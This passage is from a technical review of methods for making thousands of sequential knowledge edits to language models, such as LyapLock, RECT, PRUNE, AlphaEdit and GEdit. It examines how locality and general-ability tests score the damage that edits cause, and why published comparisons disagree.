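Liu and colleagues also added each part of GEdit to other editors and made 10,000 single-fact CounterFact edits. Setting μ separately for each edit raised the efficacy of HSE on GPT-J from 26.7 to 78.1, but it only delayed AlphaEdit's collapse on LLaMA3. Protecting the core prevented the collapse, with an efficacy of 77.8. The formula for f applies only to single edits, because facts in the same batch can interfere with one another.

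By the same formula, a history term makes it hard to edit the same subject twice. Suppose the first edit changed Darrieux's mother tongue and the second is meant to change her birthplace. Both use nearly the same key, so the history term penalises the change the second edit needs. With kkᵀ added to the penalty, the achieved fraction falls from E/(1 + E) to E/(1 + 2E), which is below one half however easy the key is. After n earlier edits with that key, it is below 1/(n + 1).

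### LyapLock: a budget for accumulated damage

A fixed λ cannot respond when damage builds up over a run. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LyapLock*, instead set a budget for the long-run average of the preservation loss,

PL(t) = ‖WₜK0 − V0‖²

where V0 holds the original model's outputs. The loss therefore counts all the drift so far and not just the latest step. The aim is to make the edits as accurate as possible while keeping the average of PL(t) at or below a limit D, which Wang and colleagues set to a multiple of the loss after one edit.

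The editor does not know which facts will come later, so it cannot solve this problem in advance. LyapLock uses a method from control theory that keeps a running record of how far the loss has exceeded the budget. With the settings in the paper, this record amounts to a weight w on the preservation loss:

w(t + 1) = max(w(t) + PL(t)/D − 1, 1)

The weight starts at 1. If the loss is 50% over the budget D for ten steps, the weight rises to 6, and preserving the old outputs has much higher priority in each new edit. When the loss is below D, the weight falls, but never below 1.

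At each step, LyapLock minimises the sum of the error on the new facts, the error on all earlier edits, and w times the preservation loss. Its solution contains terms that pull the original outputs and the earlier edits back towards their stored values. MEMIT and BetaEdit have no such terms, so they can limit new damage but, unlike LyapLock, cannot repair old damage.

The guarantee follows from adding up the changes in w. Over T steps,

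average PL ≤ D(1 + (w(T + 1) − 1)/T)

so the average stays near or below D if the weight grows much more slowly than the number of steps. The editor can always reduce the loss, because returning to the original weights would bring it to zero. That would also erase every edit, so the budget by itself says nothing about how many edits survive. It also allows the loss to exceed D for a while, and it covers only the edited layer's outputs for sampled text.

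In practice, the edits mostly survived. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, Wang and colleagues report an average editing performance of 94.4%, compared with 82.5% for the best other method they tested. Scores on general tasks stayed stable.

### Causes that lie before the update

All these constraints take the target values as given. Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the damage to overfitted targets, which their early stopping (described in the section on RECT) is meant to prevent. Their study later appeared as *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, so the findings under the two titles are not independent.

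Their other explanation is that the edited matrices grow. The model adds each layer's output to a running total, so a layer with a larger output has more influence on the answer. Before editing, the feed-forward output of layer 8 in Llama-3-8B accounted for about 1% of the combined length of all the layers' attention and feed-forward outputs. After 10,000 edits, it accounted for 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together made up 85%, so information from the rest of the model had little effect. The outputs of edited layers don't grow in every editing run. In the earlier study of norm growth, they became smaller on average.

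To limit the growth, Gupta and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the weight change to MEMIT's objective. The solution becomes

Δ = RK1ᵀ(λₚK0K0ᵀ + K1K1ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

Adding λₙI has the same effect as assuming that ordinary text uses every direction a little more than it does in the sample. This matters most in directions where K0K0ᵀ is close to zero, because MEMIT can otherwise make large changes there with almost no penalty. Shrinking a finished update by a constant factor, by contrast, would reduce it equally in all directions. The formula limits the size of each step, but it has no term that pulls the weights back towards the original model.

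The table shows both remedies on Llama-3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generality | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| with norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
| with both | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 524 |

The norm penalty improves the edits much more, but on its own it leaves the model's text as repetitive as before. Early stopping largely corrects the repetition, so the two problems seem to be at least partly separate. The penalty helped much less when Gupta and colleagues added it to AlphaEdit, perhaps because AlphaEdit's objective already penalises the size of the update.

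The way some recent editors scale their gradients also affects the targets. *More Edits, More Stable*, also presented at ICML 2026, finds that editors that keep working over long runs of edits normalise the gradients for the values using statistics collected from earlier edits. This normalisation can even let early edits make later ones more successful, and the editors' performance collapses immediately without it.

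## How tests measure behaviour on unrelated inputs

In a paper on knowledge editing, "preserved" knowledge may mean that the model still answers unrelated questions correctly, that it answers them as it did before, or that its scores on other tasks have not fallen. These results can differ. For example, an edit that changes one wrong answer to an unrelated question into another wrong answer leaves accuracy the same but changes the model's behaviour.

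Different inputs also detect different side effects. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, such as the one about Léon Blum's mother tongue, are good at detecting a new answer that has leaked to similar subjects, but not damage to arithmetic or knowledge of films. ZsRE's unconnected questions, such as who played Desmond Doss's father in *Hacksaw Ridge*, can reveal general damage but, as Meng and colleagues warned, are poor at catching side effects on similar subjects. Whole tasks, such as summarising a conversation or sitting an exam, show whether the model is still useful, but their scores hardly move if a few hundred facts change.

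### Lenient and strict scoring

CounterFact's usual test is lenient because it only checks that the right answer is more probable than the edit's new one. A strict test requires the right answer to be the model's most probable output. Suppose that after Blum's prompt a model gives "French" a probability of 30%, "a" 20% and "English" 5%. If an edit changes these to 12%, 25% and 6%, the model still passes the lenient test but fails the strict one, because "a" is now more probable than "French".

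In the appendix to *Geometry-Aware*, Liu and colleagues report both scores for the same models after 5,000 single-fact CounterFact edits. HSE is MEMIT with a history term.

| Model | Editor | Lenient locality | Strict locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | none | 83.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 71.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | none | 78.2 | 10.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | HSE | 58.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 60.8 | 4.7 |
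| LLaMA-3 | none | 89.6 | 21.6 |
| LLaMA-3 | AlphaEdit | 50.0 | 0.0 |

With AlphaEdit, GPT-J loses about a seventh of its lenient locality score but half of its strict one. The lenient loss looks smaller partly because even a collapsed model scores about 50 on that measure, as LLaMA-3 does here. GPT-J loses about a third of the lenient score it had above 50.

The choice of score can also reverse a comparison. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit is ahead of HSE under lenient scoring but behind it under strict scoring.

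Strict scoring is sometimes less sensitive than lenient scoring, because it can't detect a loss on a prompt that the model already failed before editing. The unedited GPT-J passes only 14.3% of the prompts under strict scoring. After 2,000 HSE edits to GPT-2 XL, lenient locality had fallen from 78.0 to 65.7 while strict locality was still 10.6. Lenient locality can fall in this way because the new answer can become more probable than the right one without either being the model's first choice.

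In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of CounterFact's locality prompts and had another language model judge whether its responses agreed with the dataset. About half agreed. Of those, only 35.7% passed the strict test, presumably because many responses began with other words. Of the prompts where the response disagreed with the dataset, 81.2% still passed the lenient test. So strict scoring rejects many acceptable answers, while lenient scoring gives credit for many facts the model does not seem to know.

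### Teacher forcing

ZsRE provides no second answer for comparison. Its usual locality score is the share of the correct answer's tokens that the model predicts when it is given the correct tokens before each one, a method called teacher forcing. For example, if the correct answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and each word is one token, a model that would have said "Stanford" gets the first token wrong. The test then supplies "Massachusetts", which makes "Institute of Technology" easy to guess, and the model scores 75% on a question it got wrong.

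This score hardly depends on whether the model knows the answer. When Liu and colleagues repeated their check on ZsRE, the unedited model scored 40.6% on questions where its answer had matched the dataset's and 37.6% on the rest.

Teacher-forced locality often rises after editing, as it did for SPHERE. Liu and colleagues saw it rise from 38.6% to 43.3% after 2,000 MEMIT edits, while the share of answers that fully matched the dataset rose from 0.2% to 5.1%. ZsRE's edits all have short answers, so the model may just have learned to reply in the form the test requires, and such a rise could hide a loss of knowledge.

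Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much teacher forcing inflates scores for the edits themselves. They made separate edits to Llama-3-8B to correct its answers to 3,000 questions, then changed one feature of the test at a time. The table gives the percentage scores before and after each change.

| Change to the test | Prompt | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
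| The model continues from its own tokens instead of the correct ones | question only | 98.5 → 96.7 | 96.5 → 92.9 |
| The same | with instructions | 93.0 → 85.1 | 90.7 → 78.6 |
| The model decides when to stop, instead of the test cutting its answer to the correct length | question only | 95.4 → 47.8 | 88.6 → 46.1 |
| The same | with instructions | 78.3 → 55.6 | 70.4 → 52.9 |

Teacher forcing adds between 2 and 12 points to scores here, but cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer adds far more, because it hides errors that come later. An edited model may name the first Nobel laureate in physics and then repeat the name over and over, or it may contradict itself, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

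Yang and colleagues also compared locality under the usual test and a realistic one after 1,000 single-fact edits. For WISE, which stores edits in an added memory, locality on Llama-3-8B was 74.3% under the usual test and 10.4% under the realistic one. The realistic test adds instructions, drops teacher forcing, does not cut the answer short and uses a language model to judge it, so the gap is not due to teacher forcing alone. ROME and MEMIT had almost no locality under either test. The study did not cover RECT, PRUNE or AdaEdit.

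### Comparing the model with its former self

A test can work without correct answers by comparing the edited model's predictions with the original's. Liu and colleagues do this for the first token after each question. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is a token's probability before editing and q its probability afterwards. It is zero if the probabilities are unchanged. A simpler measure is how often the most likely token stays the same. The table shows this measure beside the usual locality scores, after 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch.

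| Editor | CounterFact: lenient locality | CounterFact: same top token | ZsRE: teacher-forced locality | ZsRE: same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 100 | 38.6 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| RECT | 87.9 | 76.9 | 43.3 | 46.6 |
| PRUNE | 87.8 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 46.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 87.2 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| AdaEdit | 84.1 | 62.4 | 48.0 | 13.8 |

On ZsRE, AdaEdit has the best teacher-forced locality in the table, but the edited model's top token has changed for 86% of the questions. RECT and PRUNE score almost the same as MEMIT on every measure. This is unsurprising for PRUNE, since a single batch of edits leaves little accumulated change to shrink.

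A model's top token can change without any change in the facts it has stored. For example, a model that used to begin with "The answer is" may now begin with "Hugo", even though its stored facts may be the same. This could explain a good part of the ZsRE result, since edited models show signs of picking up the dataset's short-answer format.

To validate the new measures, Liu and colleagues reduced MEMIT's λ from 1.5 million to 150, which weakens its protection of old outputs. On CounterFact, the share of unchanged top tokens fell from 95.4% to 74.1%, while lenient locality fell only from 89.7 to 87.1. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, the lenient score fell from 85.5 to 68.5, so its insensitivity depends on the model. The experiment shows that the new measures track how much the edit disturbs the layer's outputs, but it does not show how much of that disturbance is harmful.

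An edit can also lower the probability of the right answer without changing which answer the model ranks first. In *Geometry-Aware*, Liu and colleagues tested this by making 10,000 separate CounterFact edits, each on a fresh copy of the model. GPT-J's strict locality barely changed, from 14.3 before editing to 13.8 with ROME and 14.0 with AlphaEdit, but the probability of the right answer to the locality prompts fell by an average of 5.5 percentage points with ROME and 3.0 with AlphaEdit. These drops may be large in relative terms, since the right answer is seldom GPT-J's first choice. The average also combines falls on some prompts with any rises on others, so it does not show how many answers came close to changing.

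### Testing between the prompts

Written prompts cover only a small part of what a model can receive as input. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests other inputs by adding random noise to embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. It uses 2,000 CounterFact prompts and makes three noisy versions of each, altering the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. The score for each version is the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors at the last token before and after editing, where 100 means that the direction has not changed.

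After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3 in batches of 100, ZsRE locality showed no damage from MEMIT, RECT or AlphaEdit, which all scored slightly above the unedited model's 32.0. However, similarity had fallen to between 83 and 84 on the noisy prompts, and to between 71 and 74 on a further 5,000 ordinary text prompts. PRUNE did worse, with 74.1 on the noisy prompts and 64.6 on the text prompts.

The noisy prompts also change the comparison between AlphaEdit and RECT on LLaMA-3. AlphaEdit's CounterFact locality is 77.2, well above RECT's 70.7, but on noisy prompts AlphaEdit scores 83.3 and RECT scores 83.8. AlphaEdit's advantage on that model may therefore hold only for the kind of prompt in CounterFact. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit still leads by three points on the noisy prompts.

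A similarity of 84 does not mean that 84% of the model's knowledge has survived. After ROME edited LLaMA-3, the model reproduced less than 2% of the ZsRE edits, yet the similarity was still 52. Liu and colleagues do not establish how far similarity has to fall before answers change.

The target of 100 is also a problem, because the noisy prompts are versions of the edited prompts. If a little noise doesn't change the meaning of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the answer should now be "English", and the internal vector should change. An edit that worked only for the exact wording would score better on this test than one that generalised.

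### Whole tasks and small samples

Ability tests are often small. Liu and colleagues used 200 film-review sentences and 200 MMLU questions in *Geometry-Aware*. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on n randomly chosen items is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy on 200 items, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so about one score in 20 will be more than 7 points from the true value. At 96.5% accuracy, LLaMA-3's score on the film reviews before editing, the standard error is 1.3 points. A standard error of one point at 50% accuracy would require 2,500 items.

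Testing the same items before and after editing makes the comparison more precise, by an amount that depends on how many answers change. If ten of the 200 answers change, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. Even so, small differences in these tests are hard to interpret. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, GPT-J scored 75.0 on film reviews with HSE, 76.0 with AlphaEdit and 77.0 with GEdit, so the highest and lowest scores differ by four of the 200 sentences.

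With GEdit, LLaMA-3's MMLU score rose from 62 to 64 after 1,000 edits and fell to 58 after 10,000. Neither change is clearly distinguishable from chance. With the other editors shown, the score fell to about 10, far outside the sampling error. The score is macro F1, which averages performance over the four answer letters, and a model that always picks the same letter gets about 10.

The choice of tasks can matter more than their size. *Moir* (2026) tested AlphaEdit on six tasks over runs of up to 5,000 sequential edits. Performance was stable on OLMo2 and Llama-3, but on Qwen3, scores for GSM8K mathematics and HumanEval programming fell to near zero when the preserved keys came from WikiText. With a different source of keys, they stayed near their original levels. Both tasks require the model to write out a solution, while the other four, including MMLU, are multiple-choice. A study that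 used only multiple-choice tasks might have missed the failure.

Generated text can also reveal damage that locality scores do not. Fang and colleagues report that after sequential editing of GPT-2 XL, RECT and AlphaEdit had similar locality scores (65.1 and 66.4), but RECT's fluency score was lower (480.8 against 597.9), which means that its model wrote much more repetitive text. However, the usual text tests start from the name of an edited subject, so they do not measure writing on other topics. They can also give misleading results on chat models. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) found that these models, given only a name, often stop early or write nothing, possibly because the prompt lacks their chat format.

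### Facts that ought to change

All these tests treat change as damage, but some other facts should change after an edit. If an edit changes Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model should also change its answer about which language she first spoke at home. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects, and *REACT* (2025) notes that the ability to apply an edit to related content is also called portability. A model that keeps every other answer fixed has perfect locality but misses these ripple effects.

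*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested AlphaEdit with single edits on MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that combine several facts. Across three models, AlphaEdit scored between 92% and 99% on neighbouring and unrelated facts. But it answered 30% to 58% of two-step questions correctly when they named the edited subject, and only 2% to 12% when they did not. For example, if an edit changes the capital of France, a question about the capital of Darrieux's home country does not contain the word "France", so the model may never form the key that triggers the edit.

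This failure comes from attaching the edit to the subject's name, so it is not evidence that AlphaEdit's constraint is too tight. But a constraint that protects similar keys could make the failure worse, because inputs that should reflect the edit may resemble inputs that should not change.

*ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) tested RECT and PRUNE on implied facts. In one case, it used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama-3. The model gave the new answer when asked directly, but 80 of 100 chains of questions still led back to Hogwarts. One chain asks for Harry's house, which is Gryffindor, and then for the school that Gryffindor belongs to.

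The recovery score measures how easily the old fact can still be deduced after editing. For each chain, the probabilities of the original answers are multiplied together, and the product after editing is divided by the product before. The score is the average of these ratios over all chains, with shorter chains counting for more. A separate preservation score averages the same ratio over connected facts about other subjects, such as Gryffindor's link to Hogwarts, which the edit should leave unchanged. The table shows the results for Llama-3.

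| Editor | Edits that succeed when asked directly | Recovery of the old fact | Preservation of connected facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 79.2% | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| RECT | 70.8% | 0.487 | 0.823 |
| PRUNE | 87.5% | 0.187 | 0.696 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.8% | 0.509 | 0.890 |

The recovery score measures whether the old chain of facts has broken, but not whether the model has replaced it with a consistent new one. PRUNE's score is low, which is the desired result, but the model has also lost much of the connected knowledge. Damage alone can produce this pattern. If every link loses 30% of its probability, a three-step chain keeps only about a third of its original strength. Overfitting would also lower the score, since a model that says "Ilvermorny" whenever Harry comes up can no longer name his house.

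The sample is also small. The dataset has 1,406 chains, but they seem to come from only 24 edits, because every success rate is a multiple of 1/24. On Llama-3, RECT therefore had only two fewer successful edits than MEMIT. RECT's recovery score is lower than MEMIT's on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 but higher on GPT-2 XL, so it is unclear whether RECT helps or hinders the updating of implied facts. Baser and colleagues did not test AdaEdit.

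Paraphrases give clearer evidence that a tighter constraint can suppress wanted effects, because an edit should always carry over to them. In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025), RECT kept CounterFact locality at 88.2, close to the unedited model's 89.7, but only 58.1% of the edits and 39.9% of the paraphrases succeeded. REVIVE showed a similar trade-off when it protected more directions. It is harder to tell whether implied facts are suppressed in the same way. A direct test would vary the strength of one constraint on one base editor and measure implied facts alongside locality.

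The ability tests in the papers that introduced RECT, PRUNE and AdaEdit also do not measure whether an edited model still refuses harmful requests, so stable scores on them are not evidence that editing has preserved the model's safety training.

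## Comparisons over thousands of edits

Many papers that compare methods over long runs of edits add a history term, which protects earlier edits, to their own method but not to RECT, PRUNE or AdaEdit. Their comparisons therefore can't separate the effect of constraining an update from the effect of protecting earlier edits. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in the November 2026 paper that introduced GEdit by adding each constraint to the same base editor, HSE, which is MEMIT with a history term.

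### Five constraints on one base editor

Liu and colleagues tested RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit, SPHERE and SimIE, which filters each update using the keys of earlier edits. They made 10,000 edits to each of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-3-8B in batches of 1, 20 or 200 facts, which takes 10,000, 500 or 50 weight updates. They did each run with three different orders of edits and averaged the scores. On CounterFact, an answer counts only if it is the model's top choice.

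The table shows generality and locality after 10,000 edits in batches of 200.

| Method | GPT-J, CounterFact: generality | Locality | GPT-J, ZsRE: generality | Locality | LLaMA-3, ZsRE: generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.5 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 0.0 | 37.2 |
| HSE | 67.9 | 8.6 | 86.0 | 26.4 | 83.0 | 35.5 |
| HSE + RECT | 60.5 | 9.8 | 82.3 | 26.8 | 78.7 | 36.5 |
| HSE + PRUNE | 62.5 | 9.2 | 83.3 | 26.8 | 83.3 | 35.9 |
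| HSE + AdaEdit | 58.9 | 9.7 | 81.9 | 26.7 | 74.1 | 36.1 |

All three constraints improve locality slightly. On CounterFact, HSE lowers GPT-J's locality by 5.7 points. RECT and AdaEdit recover about a fifth of that loss and PRUNE about a tenth, while generality falls by 5 to 9 points.

The locality gains on CounterFact are too large to come from the choice of prompts alone. With ten locality prompts for each of 10,000 edits, the standard error is about 0.3 points even if all ten prompts for an edit pass or fail together. Differences between the three edit orders could add to this error, but the paper's table gives only the averages.

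SPHERE and SimIE have a worse trade-off between generality and locality on ZsRE. On GPT-J, they lower generality from 86.0 to 66.7 and 62.3 respectively, while locality rises by no more than half a point. PRUNE on LLaMA-3 is the only case in which neither score falls, though both change by less than half a point.

Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of editing performance to the two-stage design. Other results fit this explanation. In *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, Wang and colleagues also found that RECT improved locality slightly and reduced generality more when the editor had a history term. Conference slides from Bosch (2026), where several of those researchers work, report that plain MEMIT with a history term performs as well as AlphaEdit, PRUNE and RECT.

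### One edit at a time

Making the same 10,000 edits one by one is much harder on the model. The next table gives generality.

| Method | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, ZsRE | LLaMA-3, CounterFact | LLaMA-3, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | 16.0 | 35.1 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| HSE + RECT | 17.5 | 38.7 | 0.0 | 75.6 |
| HSE + PRUNE | 15.9 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 73.3 |
| HSE + AdaEdit | 18.8 | 42.6 | 0.0 | 70.3 |
| HSE + SPHERE | 25.5 | 42.6 | 25.7 | 71.7 |
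| HSE + SimIE | 16.7 | 34.2 | 15.5 | 66.3 |

How much a constraint helps depends on how well the base editor is working. On LLaMA-3 with ZsRE, HSE still works after 10,000 updates, and every constraint makes the edits less general. On GPT-J, HSE has done serious damage, so most constraints help a little. On LLaMA-3 with CounterFact, HSE has collapsed, and RECT, PRUNE and AdaEdit do not prevent this. SPHERE and SimIE preserve some of the edits, but GEdit does much better, with a generality of 64.7.

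Batch size has a far larger effect than any of the three constraints. On GPT-J with CounterFact, HSE's efficacy rises from 26.7 with single edits to 82.4 with batches of 20. With RECT it rises from 30.2 to 80.2, and with AdaEdit from 30.5 to 79.7. RECT and AdaEdit therefore raise efficacy by up to four points with single edits and lower it by up to three with batches of 20, while the larger batch size raises it by about 50.

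The choice of base editor matters just as much, but no editor is best in every setting. In the GPT-J runs on CounterFact, AlphaEdit reaches an efficacy of 83.7, compared with 26.7 for HSE. On LLaMA-3 with ZsRE, however, AlphaEdit, unlike HSE, collapses under single edits.

Even with a history term, making edits one at a time can produce a different result from making them in a batch, because each update changes the keys and targets of later ones. Errors have many more chances to affect later targets over 10,000 updates than over 50.

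Rounding may also contribute. Liu and colleagues loaded the models in bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. If an editor adds its update directly to a bfloat16 weight, a change of less than about 0.2% disappears, and a change of up to about 0.4% may disappear. The format would then act as a weak version of RECT for every method in the comparison, including HSE on its own. The effect would be largest when edits are applied one at a time, since many small changes can each vanish where one larger change would survive. Repeating some runs at higher precision would test whether rounding matters.

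### A stronger penalty as the alternative

Raising λ, the weight that MEMIT and HSE put on preserving old outputs, also restrains an update. Liu and colleagues varied λ for HSE in an appendix, which allows a comparison that the RECT, PRUNE and AdaEdit papers lack. The table shows results for GPT-J after 10,000 single edits from ZsRE.

| Method | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, λ = 15,000 (the usual value) | 35.1 | 6.2 |
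| HSE, λ = 20,000 | 36.2 | 13.7 |
| HSE, λ = 15,000, with RECT | 38.7 | 8.9 |
| HSE, λ = 15,000, with PRUNE | 37.5 | 10.2 |
| HSE, λ = 15,000, with AdaEdit | 42.6 | 11.4 |

Raising λ by a third more than doubles locality and slightly improves generality. The resulting locality is higher than with RECT, PRUNE or AdaEdit. RECT and PRUNE score only one to three points higher on generality. AdaEdit compares better, with generality six points higher and locality two points lower.

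A much larger λ can also prevent a collapse that the three constraints fail to prevent. On LLaMA-3 with CounterFact, HSE scored zero on every metric with λ up to 20,000. At 50,000, its efficacy was 40.2 and its generality 29.5.

However, no single value of λ works everywhere. Generality on GPT-J with ZsRE falls to 20.5 when λ is 50,000. Even a λ of 20,000 lowers generality on LLaMA-3 with ZsRE from 82.1 to 75.6, the same score as with RECT. Liu and colleagues did not vary the strength of RECT, PRUNE or AdaEdit in the same way, so a better setting for one of them might narrow the gap. But these results give little reason to add a constraint before tuning λ.

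### General abilities

Liu and colleagues tested the models on film-review sentiment and MMLU after every 1,000 single CounterFact edits. The curves cover HSE, AlphaEdit, SPHERE, RECT and GEdit, but not PRUNE or AdaEdit.

With GEdit, LLaMA-3's accuracy on the reviews stayed above 92%, close to its original 96.5%. With each of the other four editors, it fell to chance level (50%) and stayed there. The model's MMLU score also collapsed with those four editors within the first few thousand edits. RECT therefore did not preserve these abilities over the full run, even with a history term in the base editor.

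Editing scores alone may not show this loss. After 5,000 single CounterFact edits with HSE, LLaMA-3 still gave the new answer to 87.1% of the edited prompts, but its accuracy on the reviews had dropped to 54.0%. After the same number of ZsRE edits, its review accuracy was 95.5%. SPHERE shows a similar pattern after 10,000 CounterFact edits, where the model still gives the new answer to a quarter of the paraphrases but classifies reviews at chance level.

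### Comparisons without a history term

In the best-known earlier comparison, Fang, Jiang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on 2,000 edits made in batches of 100. AlphaEdit has a history term, but the versions of MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE it was compared with apparently did not. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of AlphaEdit's lead comes from its projection.

Wang and colleagues repeated this comparison in the LyapLock paper and extended it to 5,000 and 10,000 edits. Their results at 2,000 edits are close to the originals. On GPT-2 XL, for example, RECT's locality is 65.3, compared with 65.1 originally, and AlphaEdit's is 66.0, compared with 66.4. The agreement is reassuring, but the replication is not fully independent because they took their LLaMA-3 settings from AlphaEdit.

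The table shows CounterFact results for GPT-J. The scoring is lenient, so chance level is about 50. The unedited model's locality is about 83.

| Method | Efficacy: 2,000 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 | Locality: 2,000 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 98.5 | 89.4 | 51.6 | 64.2 | 56.9 | 51.8 |
| PRUNE | 87.1 | 74.1 | 51.3 | 53.0 | 54.3 | 52.6 |
| RECT | 98.5 | 95.4 | 50.4 | 72.7 | 65.5 | 54.8 |
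| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 99.5 | 89.9 | 76.0 | 68.9 | 58.8 |

RECT delays the damage. After 5,000 edits, it leads MEMIT by six points in efficacy and nearly nine in locality, and the edited model's text is much less repetitive. By 10,000 edits, the advantage has almost gone.

The delay is shorter on LLaMA-3. After 2,000 ZsRE edits, RECT's efficacy was 86.6, compared with 39.3 for MEMIT and 0.7 for PRUNE, but after 5,000 edits all three were at or near zero. On GPT-2 XL, RECT still had an efficacy of 84.9 after 10,000 CounterFact edits, compared with 67.7 for MEMIT. But its locality was only 56.4, so it preserved the edits better than the model's answers to unrelated inputs.

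General abilities declined in a similar way. Wang and colleagues tested LLaMA-3 on six language tasks after every 1,000 CounterFact edits. With most of the older methods, scores were close to zero after 2,000 edits. Models edited with RECT or AlphaEdit kept some of their abilities for longer, but had lost almost all of them by 10,000 edits.

The LyapLock paper also tracks the preservation loss, which measures the disturbance that RECT and PRUNE are meant to limit. Both methods slowed its growth somewhat, but it kept accumulating throughout the run. When Wang and colleagues added LyapLock's budget to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT, average editing performance and general abilities improved on LLaMA-3. The gains for PRUNE and RECT show that constraining each finished update had left room to improve how the update was calculated.

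One of the 10,000 CounterFact edits changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, and the paper shows what LLaMA-3 wrote about it after all the edits. With RECT, the model produced a programming term, a car brand, two languages and a row of colons. With PRUNE, it repeated words such as "Advisor" and "Patron". With AlphaEdit, it repeatedly listed languages, including English. With LyapLock, it wrote a fluent sentence giving English as her mother tongue, but then invented an American birth and a Spanish-speaking mother.

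### Single edits without a history term

In the BetaEdit paper, Liu and colleagues tested the three constraints without a history term on single edits. The constraints still worked after 300 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3.

| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.4 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| RECT | 84.0 | 58.0 | 17.0 |
| PRUNE | 88.0 | 60.0 | 17.5 |
| AdaEdit | 90.0 | 63.0 | 18.5 |
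| MEMIT with a history term | 99.3 | 61.0 | 21.5 |

By 5,000 edits, RECT, PRUNE and AdaEdit scored zero on every measure, while MEMIT with a history term still had an efficacy of 87.1. The three constraints also scored zero at that point on GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, and on both ZsRE and CounterFact.

This may be because weight changes can still build up under RECT, which deletes part of each update without checking whether the rest repeats the direction of earlier ones. In the BetaEdit test described earlier, RECT only somewhat slowed the growth of the accumulated change.

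For RECT, PRUNE and AdaEdit, every efficacy and generality score at 300 edits on GPT-J and LLaMA-3 is a whole number, whereas most scores for the other locate-then-edit methods are not. Liu and colleagues may have rounded the scores for these three methods. If so, small differences between the three are unreliable, but a collapse to zero would still be clear.

### Why the studies disagree

The history term explains much of the disagreement. In the BetaEdit experiments, the three constraints replace this term and fail within 5,000 edits made one at a time. In the GEdit experiments, they are added to it, and all three still work after 10,000 edits in batches of 200. The contrast is more convincing because the two papers share a first author and many settings.

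The number of weight updates also explains why RECT helped for several thousand edits in the LyapLock runs on GPT-J but for only a few hundred in earlier tests that made one edit at a time. The LyapLock runs made edits in batches of 100, so 5,000 edits took only 50 updates. A claim that a method lasts for 5,000 edits therefore means little without the batch size.

The dataset has a less predictable effect. With a history term and single edits, LLaMA-3 still works after 10,000 ZsRE edits but collapses on CounterFact, possibly because CounterFact's false facts require larger changes. Without a history term, however, MEMIT on GPT-J scored lower on ZsRE than on CounterFact after 5,000 edits, partly because CounterFact's scoring is lenient.

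PRUNE's results vary the most. It kept LLaMA-2 usable after editing in its own paper, changed little in *The Labyrinth and the Thread* and did worse than plain MEMIT in much of the LyapLock comparison. The original method shrinks the accumulated update, usually once at the end of the run, but the GEdit and BetaEdit papers describe it as a constraint on each new update. When the editor is working properly, the original rule would leave most single updates unchanged. But PRUNE lowered GPT-J's generality from 67.9 to 62.5 in the GEdit test, which suggests that Liu and colleagues used a different threshold or function.

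PRUNE's poor results in the LyapLock paper are harder to explain. After 2,000 edits to GPT-J, it had reduced locality as well as efficacy. The logarithm's base may have been too small for these weights, in which case PRUNE can enlarge side effects. Interactions between the edited layers could also be responsible.

A similar uncertainty applies to RECT. The GEdit and BetaEdit papers describe it as removing entries of small magnitude, whereas the LyapLock paper correctly describes it as ranking changes relative to the original weights. If their code matches their descriptions, the first two papers tested a different filter. That filter would probably be gentler, since keeping the largest absolute changes preserves more of an update's size. The GEdit comparison could then underestimate how much the real RECT reduces generality.

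### How far the results can be trusted

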